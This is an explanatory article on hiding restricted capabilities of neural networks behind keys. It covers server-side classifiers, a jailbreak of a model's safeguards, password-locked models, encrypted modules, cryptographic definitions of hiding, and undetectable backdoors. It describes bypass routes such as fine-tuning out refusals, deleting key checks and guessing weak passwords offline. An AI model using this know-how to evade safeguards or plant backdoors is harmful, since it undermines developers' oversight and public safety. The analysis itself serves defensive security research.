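# Proving or testing that a neural network's restricted capabilities stay hidden without a key

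## Restricted capabilities, keys and attackers

A locked model is a neural network that gives everyone its ordinary abilities but reserves certain others for people who hold a secret key. A reserved ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, is called a restricted capability. The key may be a password, a decryption key or a recipe for rearranging the network's internal numbers. Whatever works without the key is the public part. An attacker may guess or forge the key, or may reach the restricted capability without passing the key check at all. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the second kind of attack.

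### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A large language model is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a big model has many billions of them. The developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the model's prediction of the next word. After enough text, the model can write code and answer questions.

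Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and continue training it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, using a small fraction of the original compute. A variant that takes even less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on module, called an adapter, whose output the network adds to its own. Adapters can be attached and removed, so one base model can serve many purposes.

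Training spreads an ability, such as answering virology questions, over many weights that are also used for other abilities, and the weights aren't labeled by subject. A developer therefore can't password-protect the relevant weights like a folder.

### Why restrict an ability

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. The same task can serve helpful or harmful ends. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and someone who can find a software flaw to fix it can also find one to break in. Anthropic found another example while testing its model Claude Mythos 5. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a small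 virus used to carry gene therapies into the body, though nobody had trained them for this task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help somebody design a dangerous virus.

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the permissions the job needs. The cleanest way to apply it here would be to train a separate model for each class of user, leaving virology papers out of one and hacking papers out of another. Roland and colleagues call this the gold standard but consider it out of reach for the largest models, because *N* combinations of abilities need *N* training runs. Their own method, modular pretraining, gets close to the same result by training removable modules within a single run. Besides dangerous capabilities, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers knowledge that a model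 draws from private or licensed data.

### Locks on a server

While a model's weights stay on the developer's own computers, the developer can restrict an ability mostly by controlling who may ask for what. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable's requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos users.

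Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals. The key to a tier is, in effect, a verified identity. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its registration number. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

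Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a trial in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking challenges, and the results depended heavily on the access tier. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Because the model was the same every time, the lack of any successes without special access reflects the safeguards, not an inability to do the tasks. A thief with the weights could presumably run the model without those safeguards.

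A developer can also switch off or repair a model it serves. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, apparently because it had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

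### Locks that travel with the weights

None of these protections work once the weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it serves from its own machines, and went back to the previous version after finding that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and which was drawing more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Shipping a filter with the weights does little good because users can choose not to run it.

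In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot used a blunter method for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyber-related data from the training material before publishing the weights. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precaution. The removal therefore reduced the model's hacking ability fairly little, and it did so for everyone, including defenders. A lock that held after release would let a developer publish one model and still reserve the ability for people it trusts. It would have to be far stronger than any lock on a server, because attackers would have their own copy of the model.

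### Where the key acts

The simplest place for a key is the prompt. The developer trains the model to do well at the restricted task when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues used the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" as their default password, and trained the model to answer like a weaker one when the password was missing or wrong. Every lock needs a verifier, a rule that decides whether a valid key is present. Here the verifier is learned behavior stored in the model's weights. The weights also contain the restricted capability, and further training can bring it out without a password. El Feghali and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the whole approach.

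Alternatively, the developer can keep the ability in a separate component, such as an adapter, and give only authorised users the component or the means to decrypt it. An outsider then lacks the weights that produce the ability, provided that training left no trace of it in the public part. El Feghali and colleagues object that withholding weights defeats the purpose of an open release, and that distributing components securely becomes impractical with larger models and more access tiers.

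Tiered Language Models put the key in the arrangement of the weights. Everyone receives all the weights, and the key lists small groups of them to swap, covering about 5% of the total. Users get the public version of the model unless they make these swaps first, which gives them the restricted version. The key contains only positions, not weight values, so it is tiny compared with an adapter. However, an attacker already has every weight value the restricted capability needs, in the wrong order.

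### What the attacker has

How well any of these designs holds up depends on the attacker. The weakest attacker, such as an ordinary Fable 5 customer, has black-box access, meaning they can only send queries and read the answers. They can rephrase a request, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or try passwords, but the service's owner can monitor the attempts and close the account.

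An attacker with the full weights and the code that runs them has white-box access and is no longer monitored. They can delete filters, study the network's internal signals as it runs, alter individual weights, and try passwords as fast as the hardware allows.

The most worrying attacker has the model's weights, relevant data and serious computing power. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played this role at OpenAI before the release of gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise who can collect data on the harmful subject and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Roland and colleagues tested their modules against an attacker with far fewer resources, who had only 512 passages of text, or about half a million tokens (word fragments). They acknowledge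 that a better-resourced attacker should expect to recover part of the ability even from a model that never saw the dangerous data.

Both of these attackers "have the weights and can fine-tune", yet a lock that stops the one with fewer resources may not stop the other. A claim about a lock therefore means little without an attacker budget, which is a limit on the computation, data and queries the attacker may use. Beyond some budget the lock no longer matters, because an attacker who can train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need the locked one.

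The designer of a locked model should assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, including the architecture, the training method and how the lock works. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must stay secure even if it falls into enemy hands. If the model's weights are released, the attacker can read most of this information from the download. The principle rules out some designs, such as hiding an adapter in the public release under a misleading name.

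### What a cryptographic proof promises

Suppose the attacker lacks only the key, which is 128 random bits. There are 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need roughly eleven billion years to try them all. An attacker who makes *q* different guesses succeeds with probability *q*/2^128, so even 2^80 guesses (about 1.2 × 10^24) give a chance of around one in 280 trillion.

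The 128 in this example is the security parameter, written λ, which the designer raises to make attacks harder. As λ grows, cryptographers want the honest user's work to grow only moderately, for example like λ² or λ³, while the attacker's chance of success becomes negligible. A probability is negligible if, for every constant *c*, it stays below 1/λ^*c* once λ is large enough. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not. The definition only describes what happens as λ grows, so an actual product still needs specific numbers, such as the 128 above.

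Guessing is the simplest attack, but an attacker might also use mathematics to find the key without trying the candidates one by one. For nearly all the cryptography in practical use, nobody has proved that this is impossible. Cryptographers instead rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that nobody can solve a given mathematical problem with feasible computation. For example, they assume that no ordinary computer can feasibly recover two large, well-chosen prime numbers from their product. People believe such assumptions because many years of attempts to solve the problems have failed, but someone could still find a method that works.

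A reduction is a proof that ties a particular scheme to a hard problem of this sort. It describes a procedure for using any attacker who breaks the scheme to solve the problem. The procedure gives the attacker instances of the problem disguised as the scheme, then converts the attacker's output into solutions. If the procedure works and nobody can solve the problem, then nobody can break the scheme. The procedure doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so the proof also covers attackers nobody has thought of yet.

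The recipe's overhead also matters. If it has to run the attacker a million times, it turns a one-hour attack into a way of solving the problem that takes more than a century, which may not contradict any assumption about how hard the problem is.

Everything described so far protects only the key. Nobody will guess a password of 128 random bits, but the restricted capability of a password-locked model remains in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it out. A useful proof must bound the attacker's chance of obtaining the capability by any route, including routes that bypass the verifier. Such a proof would cover every attacker within the stated budget if the hardness assumption is true.

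The alternative is an extraction test, in which people without the key try to get the restricted capability by prompting, fine-tuning or analysing the weights. A test doesn't depend on unproved mathematics and works on models of any size, but it covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Anthropic had evidence of roughly this kind for Fable 5. Before the launch, its own teams and outside groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic still thought it likely that somebody would find one eventually, and it didn't claim to have stopped narrower jailbreaks. By Anthropic's account, the narrower jailbreak that led to the government's order consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

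## What "hidden without the key" has to mean

Getting round Fable 5's safeguards took no stolen password and no forged ID. So when a developer says that a capability is hidden without the key, it matters which of these four claims the developer is making:

- (a) Silence: in ordinary use without the key, the model shows no sign of the restricted capability.
- (b) Key secrecy: nobody can find or forge the key.
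- (c) Hiding: nobody without the key can get the capability out of the locked model by any route.
- (d) Undetectability: nobody without the key can tell the locked model from one with nothing locked inside.

A developer who wants to keep a dangerous ability from the public needs that ability to be hidden. Silence is easier to test than hiding, and key secrecy is easier to prove, but the two together don't guarantee hiding.

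### Silence and key secrecy are not enough

A password check can hide a model's capabilities from people who use the software as intended, but not from people who can modify it. Suppose a developer puts such a check in front of a model that is very good at hacking. The check runs the user's password through a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody knows how to reverse, and compares the result with a stored value. If the two match, the strong model answers; otherwise, a weak model does. With a random 128-bit password, nobody will find the key. But if the developer publishes the whole package, anyone who has it can delete the check and use the strong model. If the password is instead trained into the weights, fine-tuning can unlock the hacking ability without it.

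OpenAI's gpt-oss has no key, but it shows that a model's refusal to answer can be weak evidence that its capabilities are hidden. On Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues then fine-tuned it as an attacker would, and it scored higher than the human experts. They attribute the gains partly to the loss of refusals and partly to new learning, but the final score doesn't show how much came from each.

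Researchers who try to make trained models forget things have a similar problem. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that evaluations commonly count a model as having forgotten something once it stops giving the expected answer. Rephrasing the question or asking it in another language often brings the answer back. Fine-tuning the model a little or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory) can also bring it back.

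Access control does not require undetectability. If a developer publishes an encrypted file next to the public weights, everyone can see that something is locked, but this makes the file no easier to decrypt. The tiered models of El Feghali and colleagues, which unlock through a secret rearrangement of their weights, also fail (d). A simple detector that looks at the size of the weights can identify some of the weights the key moves, with an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of about 54%. A developer who announces a lock does not need to hide its existence, but these traces might help an attacker narrow the search for the key, which would endanger (b) and (c).

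### A game with a reference model

No developer can promise (c) in absolute terms, since enough fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues accept, can undo any model's safeguards. A more realistic promise is that the locked model is hardly more useful to an attacker than a comparable model that never had the capability. Cryptographers write promises of this kind as games, and a suitable one goes like this:

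1. The developer draws a random key and produces the locked model, *L*. The developer also trains or chooses a reference model, *R*, which never had the restricted capability.
2. One attacker, *A*, receives *L*, either as weights or as a service to query. Another attacker, *A*′, receives *R* in the same form. Both also get the same side information, *z*.
3. *A* may spend a budget *B*, and *A*′ may spend *B*′, which is only slightly larger. Each hands back a working system, such as a fine-tuned model.
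4. A referee grades both systems on the restricted task, with questions the attackers haven't seen.

The capability counts as hidden if, for every attacker *A* with budget *B*, there is an attacker *A*′ with budget *B*′ such that

> Pr[*A*(*L*, *z*) scores at least *s*] ≤ Pr[*A*′(*R*, *z*) scores at least *s*] + ε.

The probabilities are taken over all the randomness in the key, the training, the questions and the attackers' own choices. The second attacker may use a different method from the first, because an attack that exploits a quirk of the locked model might be useless on the reference model. A fair comparison measures the first attacker's success against the best that anyone could achieve on the reference model.

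A developer could satisfy this inequality by giving everybody the reference model and throwing the key away. The definition must therefore also require that the key reliably unlocks a score of at least *s* and that the public part performs well on ordinary tasks.

### What the symbols commit the developer to

The terms of this definition are choices, and a developer can get any of them wrong.

The budget *B* determines which attackers the promise covers, and *B*′ has to be close to it. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss comes close to running the game with real measurements, although the model has no lock. The study had a seven-figure attacker budget and used reference models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about three to five points more than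 DeepSeek's model with web browsing. But Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned only their own model, so the budgets were unequal. This errs on the side of caution, since the same fine-tuning would presumably have raised the reference models' scores and shrunk the gap. If a tester instead put more effort into the reference model than into the locked one, a lock that leaks would look secure.

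The gap between *B* and *B*′ matters for the same reason. If a proof only works when *B*′ is ten times as large as *B*, the locked model could reduce the resources an attacker needs by 90% and its restricted capabilities would still count as hidden.

The side information *z* needs more care than it seems to. In 1977 Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) showed that a useful database can't meet this standard in general. In its example, an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of average heights reveals her exact height to that attacker, even if she isn't in it. The proof constructs such side information by combining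 a secret with something useful that the database reveals. An attacker learns almost nothing from the combination without the database.

The same trick works against a locked model. Here *z* is a restricted fact, written as a string of digits, with a fingerprint computed from the released weights added to it digit by digit. Anyone with the release can compute the fingerprint, subtract it and read the fact. Someone with only the reference model sees what look like random digits. The first attacker wins and the second loses even though the lock has leaked nothing, so no lock could pass if *z* could be anything.

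The developer must therefore say what *z* may contain. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, it should include the lock's design and the training method. It should probably also include a sample of the restricted data, because real attackers may have one. It can include answers that an authorised user has posted online, and an attacker can train either model on them. It can't include the key or a puzzle that someone with the key has built from the finished weights.

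A cryptographer would want ε to be negligible. Larger values can be dangerous for a model that anyone can download. Suppose ε is one in a million, and three million people, roughly a month's downloads of gpt-oss, each make one independent attempt. The bound would then allow a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds. One success is enough, because that person can publish the unlocked version.

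What counts as a break depends on the task and the score *s*. To test whether a locked model could keep private facts, El Feghali and colleagues invented people with exact salaries, such as a doctor named Alice who earns $83,472. Under their stricter measure, exact match, an answer counts only if every token is right. An attacker who learns that Alice earns about $83,000 scores nothing, although that is close enough for many purposes. The same problem arises with skills. If the developer sets *s* at the level that authorised users reach, getting nine-tenths of the way there doesn't count as a break. Proving the inequality for a whole range of scores would help, but somebody still has to choose the test questions, and few developers can freely ask about real weapons. Most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

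### Choosing the reference model

The reference model *R* is the hardest choice. If *R* can already do the task, even a model with no lock passes.

Research on making models forget offers a natural candidate for a definition. In the strict sense defended by Yoon and colleagues, machine unlearning makes a trained model indistinguishable from one retrained without a specified set of examples. This definition works well when a customer withdraws 500 documents, because the documents to leave out are known, but less well for an ability. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate removing the influence of particular examples, which they call untraining, from removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent. The right comparison for removing a behaviour is a model trained without any instance of it, but they acknowledge that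 listing every instance may be impossible in practice.

Even a complete list wouldn't settle the matter, because a model can get examples right that it never saw by generalising from the rest of its training. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes abilities that come from combining basic skills, such as language understanding and reasoning, and that nobody can trace to particular examples. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a safety filter. If they can, whether a model "never had the capability" is a matter of degree.

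Someone also has to decide where the capability ends. In Yoon and colleagues' bomb-making example, a model could lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. If the developer trains the reference model without any chemistry, an attacker who starts from it has to teach it chemistry too. The locked model may then fail the game just because its public part includes ordinary chemistry. If the reference model keeps nearly everything, it may already do half the task, and a poor lock will pass.

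For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose models already available for download as the baseline. Comparing against them measures how much danger a release adds to what already exists, whereas comparing against a model retrained without the restricted data measures what that data contributed. If a rival published an equally capable open model tomorrow, the added danger by OpenAI's measure would fall to about zero, but the lock would be exactly as strong or weak as before. A regulator might care more about the added danger, and a company protecting licensed data more about the lock. Someone has to choose between the two baselines, because mathematics can only be used to work out the consequences of that choice.

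### Secrets and skills

How much a lock can achieve depends on how easily an attacker could get the same capability elsewhere. Two of the experiments by El Feghali and colleagues are near opposite ends of this scale.

In one experiment, researchers invented 400 people and gave each an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The salaries were whole-dollar amounts between $25,000 and $425,000, so a blind guess at one is right about once in 400,000 tries. A complete biography has around four trillion possible values. An attacker with only the reference model has to guess, and more computing power doesn't help because the model doesn't contain the information. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore close to ε for any budget. If an attacker recovers the salaries from the locked model without the key, the lock has failed to hide them.

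In this case, the comparison accounts for side information. Suppose the attacker already has half of the biographies. No two people share a profession, and the researchers drew the professions from a list of just over 400, so the attacker can rule out 200 of them and is about twice as likely to guess each remaining person's profession correctly. This helps the attacker equally with either model, so it cancels out of the comparison.

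The researchers ran an attack much like this. They fine-tuned three models on 200 of the biographies: an ordinary model, a tiered model that had never seen the biographies, and a tiered model whose locked configuration had memorised all 400. All three learned the 200 perfectly, but none recalled anything about the other 200, even after 100 passes through the data. The locked model therefore did no better than the two reference models, as the inequality requires. However, this was only one kind of attack, and El Feghali and colleagues say that they offer no cryptographic proof.

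Real private facts are less random than these. Doctors tend to earn more than cleaners, so a reference model would guess a doctor's salary correctly much more often than one time in 400,000. A test of the lock should therefore count only what an attacker learns beyond what the reference model can guess.

In the other experiment, the researchers taught Spanish to the locked configuration of their larger model, using four billion tokens from FineWeb2, a collection of web text. The public configuration didn't improve at Spanish. But anyone can download FineWeb2. In a comparison at a smaller scale, the researchers trained an ordinary model on two billion tokens of the same Spanish text, and it predicted Spanish about as well as the unlocked tiered model. Their own fine-tuning run at that scale took about two and a half hours on eight H100 graphics processors. An attacker with similar computing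 power could presumably train a model to the same level of Spanish without the key.

If *B* is 100 processor-hours, both attackers learn Spanish from public text and reach the score, so the inequality holds however bad the lock is. At one processor-hour, the reference attacker probably fails, so the inequality tests whether the locked model offers a shortcut.

Hiding a skill can't make it more expensive to obtain than learning it elsewhere. That cost tends to fall as hardware gets cheaper and open models improve, so a claim that a skill is hidden must include a date as well as a budget for obtaining it. So far, researchers have measured this cost but not proved it.

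Most dangerous capabilities draw on both public and private knowledge. Much of virology is in textbooks, which an attacker can use to teach it to a model, but unpublished laboratory results are much harder to get from elsewhere. A developer who locks up "virology" as a whole is therefore making a strong claim about the unpublished results and a much weaker one about the textbook material, and a single overall test score can easily obscure the difference.

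### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The nearest published definitions come from work on the opposite problem, in which a malicious trainer deceives the people inspecting the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

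The paper defines three properties, all of them for efficient observers, meaning ones whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security parameter:

- Black-box undetectability: an observer who can only query a classifier has at most a negligible advantage in telling whether it has a backdoor or came from the honest training method.
- White-box undetectability: the same holds for an observer who has the complete description of the classifier, including its weights.
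- Non-replicability: an observer who has seen many doctored inputs, even ones made to order, is at most negligibly better at producing a new one than somebody who has seen only the model.

Non-replicability, like hiding, is defined by comparison, and for a similar reason. Ordinary classifiers often have inputs where a small change flips the answer. A definition that forbade outsiders from finding any such change might be impossible to satisfy, so Goldwasser and colleagues require only that seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help outsiders find one.

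"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main theorems. One shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, any training method can be altered to produce models with a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. Such schemes exist if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is about as weak an assumption as cryptographers make. Somebody who inspects the model itself may still notice the backdoor.

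The other theorem gives white-box undetectability, but only for models trained with random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's single hidden layer with random cosine functions and trains just the final layer. The theorem assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. The solver gets many random vectors, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and must decide whether the numbers are random or follow a slightly noisy repeating pattern along one secret direction. An efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much of post-quantum cryptography relies on those problems being hard. Anyone who sees one doctored input can doctor others, so this backdoor is easy to replicate. The paper has a similar white-box result for another kind of network with one hidden layer,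 under a different assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later achieved both white-box undetectability and non-replicability for models that the trainer has obfuscated.

None of this hides an announced capability, although the two goals are related. If an efficient attacker could extract a capability from the locked model but not from the reference model, an observer with an unlabelled model could run the attack, grade the result and tell which model it was. A proof of white-box undetectability against the right reference model would therefore also rule out every such attack whose results the observer can grade. It would not rule out attacks that work equally well on both models.

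That gap matters for the Fourier theorem. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed whether outsiders could do as well without the key. In the construction based on Continuous Learning With Errors, outsiders can do better than the key holder, so the key gives no special power even though the backdoor is undetectable.

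Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result without this weakness for deep networks that take whole-number inputs, compress them with a fixed random first layer and meet a smoothness condition in the later layers. The key holder can pair any input with a different one that the network treats as nearly identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outsider can produce pairs anywhere near as close. The undetectability is also statistical, so even an observer with unlimited computing power has only a small edge. If the first layer compresses its input ten-thousandfold, the edge is around 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This result comes closer to hiding a capability because it limits what outsiders can do, but the ability it denies them, producing such pairs of inputs, is far from a skill like virology.

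It also matters whose computer runs the model. The firm's key is valuable because the bank runs the classifier. Anyone could edit their own copy to approve every loan, but they would gain nothing by it. A restricted capability, however, is valuable on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can edit the model freely. The theorem based on digital signatures limits which inputs an outsider can find, but not what an outsider can get by changing the model.

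A locked model with a short key also cannot be undetectable in the statistical sense. The networks of Bogdanov and colleagues are undetectable in this sense because honestly trained networks contain close pairs too, and an observer with unlimited computing power would find them in either. The same observer could try every possible key, and would find one that unlocks the capability in the locked model but none that does so in the reference model. Any proof that a capability is hidden behind a short key therefore has to assume a limit on the attacker's computation.

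## Encrypting the restricted part

The simplest locking method with a security proof is to encrypt the weights that provide the restricted capability. The developer puts the capability in a separate module, such as an adapter, and publishes that module as an encrypted file alongside the rest of the model, which is left unencrypted. Decrypting the file with the right key produces working weights, while a wrong key produces noise, so there is no separate key check for an attacker to delete.

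Everyone can download the same files, and only the key has to be sent separately. The key is 16 bytes, however large the module is. This weakens El Feghali and colleagues' objection to distributing components separately. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that could store such a module. The format encrypts each weight matrix under its own key, and authorised users' software fetches the keys from a separate server.

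### Why the encrypted file doesn't help

The proof relies on a standard property of good ciphers, semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982. It would be natural to call a cipher secure if an attacker can say nothing about the encrypted message. But the attacker may already know something about it, as Lindell explains in *How To Simulate It* (2017), for instance that it is English text. The definition therefore compares two attackers with the same side information, only one of whom has the encrypted message. A cipher is semantically secure if, for every efficient attacker *A* with the encrypted message, there is an efficient attacker *A*′ without it such that

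> Pr[*A*(Enc(*X*), *h*) = *f*] ≤ Pr[*A*′(*h*) = *f*] + ε.

Here *X* is the message, *h* is the side information (including the message's length), *f* is any fact about the message that the attackers want to find, and ε is negligible. The game with a reference model has the same form, with a score on the restricted task in place of *f*.

Now let *P* be the public part of the model, *M* the module's weights and *z* the attacker's side information. The attacker receives *P*, *z* and an encryption of *M* under a random key. The proof goes as follows:

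1. Let *p*(module) be the attacker's chance of producing a system that scores at least *s* on the restricted task.
2. Replace the encrypted module with an encryption of equally many zeros, and leave everything else alone. Let *p*(zeros) be the attacker's chance now. The encrypted file no longer contains anything about the module.
3. Suppose *p*(module) is noticeably higher than *p*(zeros). Then anyone can use the attacker to break the cipher. Take an encrypted file that holds either the module or zeros, hand it to the attacker with *P* and *z*, and grade the system that comes back. If it scores at least *s*, guess "module"; otherwise guess "zeros". The guess "module" comes up with probability *p*(module) for one kind of file and *p*(zeros) for the other, so the test tells them apart with an advantage of *p*(module) − *p*(zeros). If the cipher is secure, that difference is at most a negligible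 ε.
4. Encrypting zeros requires no knowledge of the module. A second attacker who has only *P* and *z* can therefore draw a fresh key, encrypt the zeros and run the first attacker's method on the result. This succeeds with probability exactly *p*(zeros).
5. So whatever the first attacker achieves with the full release, the second achieves with the public part alone, except for a difference of at most ε.

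Like any reduction, this one applies whether the attacker prompts the model, fine-tunes it or dissects its weights. Compared with the first attacker, the second needs only enough extra compute to encrypt one file, which takes a laptop less than a second for a hundred-megabyte module.

Step 3 relies on the hardness assumption. In Lindell's example, the cipher stretches a short key into a pseudorandom string as long as the message. No efficient test can distinguish such a string from truly random bits. The cipher then flips each bit of the message where the string has a 1. If the string were truly random, the result would be random too, whatever the message was, so an encrypted module would look exactly like encrypted zeros. Anyone who can tell the two files apart can therefore tell the pseudorandom string from a random one. In practice, the string would usually come from the Advanced Encryption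 Standard (AES), and nobody has proved that AES passes every efficient test.

The side information can even include part of the module, since it helps both attackers equally. As in the game with a reference model, the side information can't depend on the key or the finished release.

### Random keys and guessable passwords

An attacker who makes 2^80 guesses at a random 128-bit key has a 2^−48 probability of finding it. Even if three million people each made that many guesses at the same key, the chance that any of them would find it is at most about one in 94 million. If nobody has a better method than guessing, this bound applies to every attack.

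Encryption usually fails to protect the restricted part if the key comes from a password that a person can remember. The definition of semantic security assumes that a program draws the key at random, which isn't true of a password someone chooses. Security then depends on how many passwords an attacker has to try. This is often expressed as entropy, where a uniformly random choice among 2^*n* possibilities has *n* bits. Eight random lowercase letters have about 38 bits, and a machine that tests a billion passwords a second can try every combination in about three and a half minutes. If the developer picks one of the ten million most likely passwords, the same machine needs at most a hundredth of a second.

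The attacker also needs to recognise a correct guess, which is easy with neural networks. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) encrypts the neurons (the individual units of a network) that matter most for each restricted task. Its software can try all of a user's keys on each neuron and identify the right one from the decrypted weights. With a wrong key, weights stored as 16-bit decimals include extremely large values, and weights stored as 8-bit integers are spread evenly over the whole range, unlike those of a trained network. This check worked every time on the models tested. An attacker could use it to test password guesses offline, with no limit on attempts.

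The developer can make guessing take longer by using a deliberately slow function to convert the password into a key. If each attempt takes a tenth of a second, ten thousand processors need 24 days to try every combination of eight random letters, but less than two minutes to try the ten million likely passwords. Letting a computer draw all 128 bits is safer, as is using ten words drawn at random from a list of 7,776, which gives 129 bits. The developer can't fix a weak password later, because people will keep the old encrypted file.

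The algorithm printed in *SECNEURON* derives a "64-bit AES key", although AES keys have at least 128 bits. This may be an error in the text. If the keys really had only 64 random bits, a million machines each testing a billion keys a second could try them all in about five hours.

### What the public part can already do

The proof compares the full release with the public part alone, so it holds even if the public part already has expert-level virology ability, or if an attacker can give it that ability with a few hours of fine-tuning.

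The public part must also be compared with a reference model that never had the capability. Cryptography can't help with this second comparison, so evaluators have to measure what the public part can do and how easily an attacker can improve it.

Wang and colleagues' method has this gap because it chooses which neurons to encrypt after ordinary training. It scores each neuron by how active it is on one task, minus a penalty for its activity on others, and encrypts the top scorers. Users authorised for either of two tasks get the neurons that both tasks share. Encrypting the code neurons reduced accuracy at generating malicious code from 59% to 15%. The paper includes a proof that the encryption is secure, assuming that removing a task's neurons pushes performance on that task below a chosen threshold. This assumption doesn't cover an attacker who trains the model further after the neurons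 are removed.

### Training a module that comes off cleanly

The best recent attempt to make a capability separable builds the separation in from the start of training. Roland and colleagues call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a standard language model contains a large block of weights called an MLP. GRAM adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each restricted subject, and the layer sums the outputs of whichever blocks are switched on. Labels on the training text determine which weights learn from it:

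- On general text, the public weights always learn. In a fifth of the batches, the training program also switches on one randomly chosen module and lets it learn, so that the model works well with modules on or off.
- On restricted text, such as virology papers, the program switches on the matching module, which always learns. The public weights learn from only half of these batches.

To withhold a subject, the developer deletes its module. With four modules, one training run gives sixteen possible combinations.

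Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version, in which the public weights stay frozen whenever the model learns from restricted text. At the settings above, which the team used for its main experiments on real data, the public part does learn directly from restricted text. This matters for a lock because encrypting the restricted part doesn't hide what the public part has learned. In an experiment with children's stories, letting the public part learn from restricted text more often improved the model on general stories but left more of the supposedly removed topics in the public part.

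Roland and colleagues propose deleting the modules before an open release, or switching them on for authorised deployments. Encrypting them is only an illustration here. For an encrypted release, the relevant question is what the paper's experiments show about the public part.

### How the team measured removal

The team scored its models with a compute ratio. It trained an ordinary baseline model of the same size on all the data and recorded the baseline's loss, a measure of errors in predicting text, on each subject throughout training. A model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of its training that the baseline needed to predict that subject equally well. A model that scores 1 matches the finished baseline, and one that scores 0.5 matches the baseline halfway through training.

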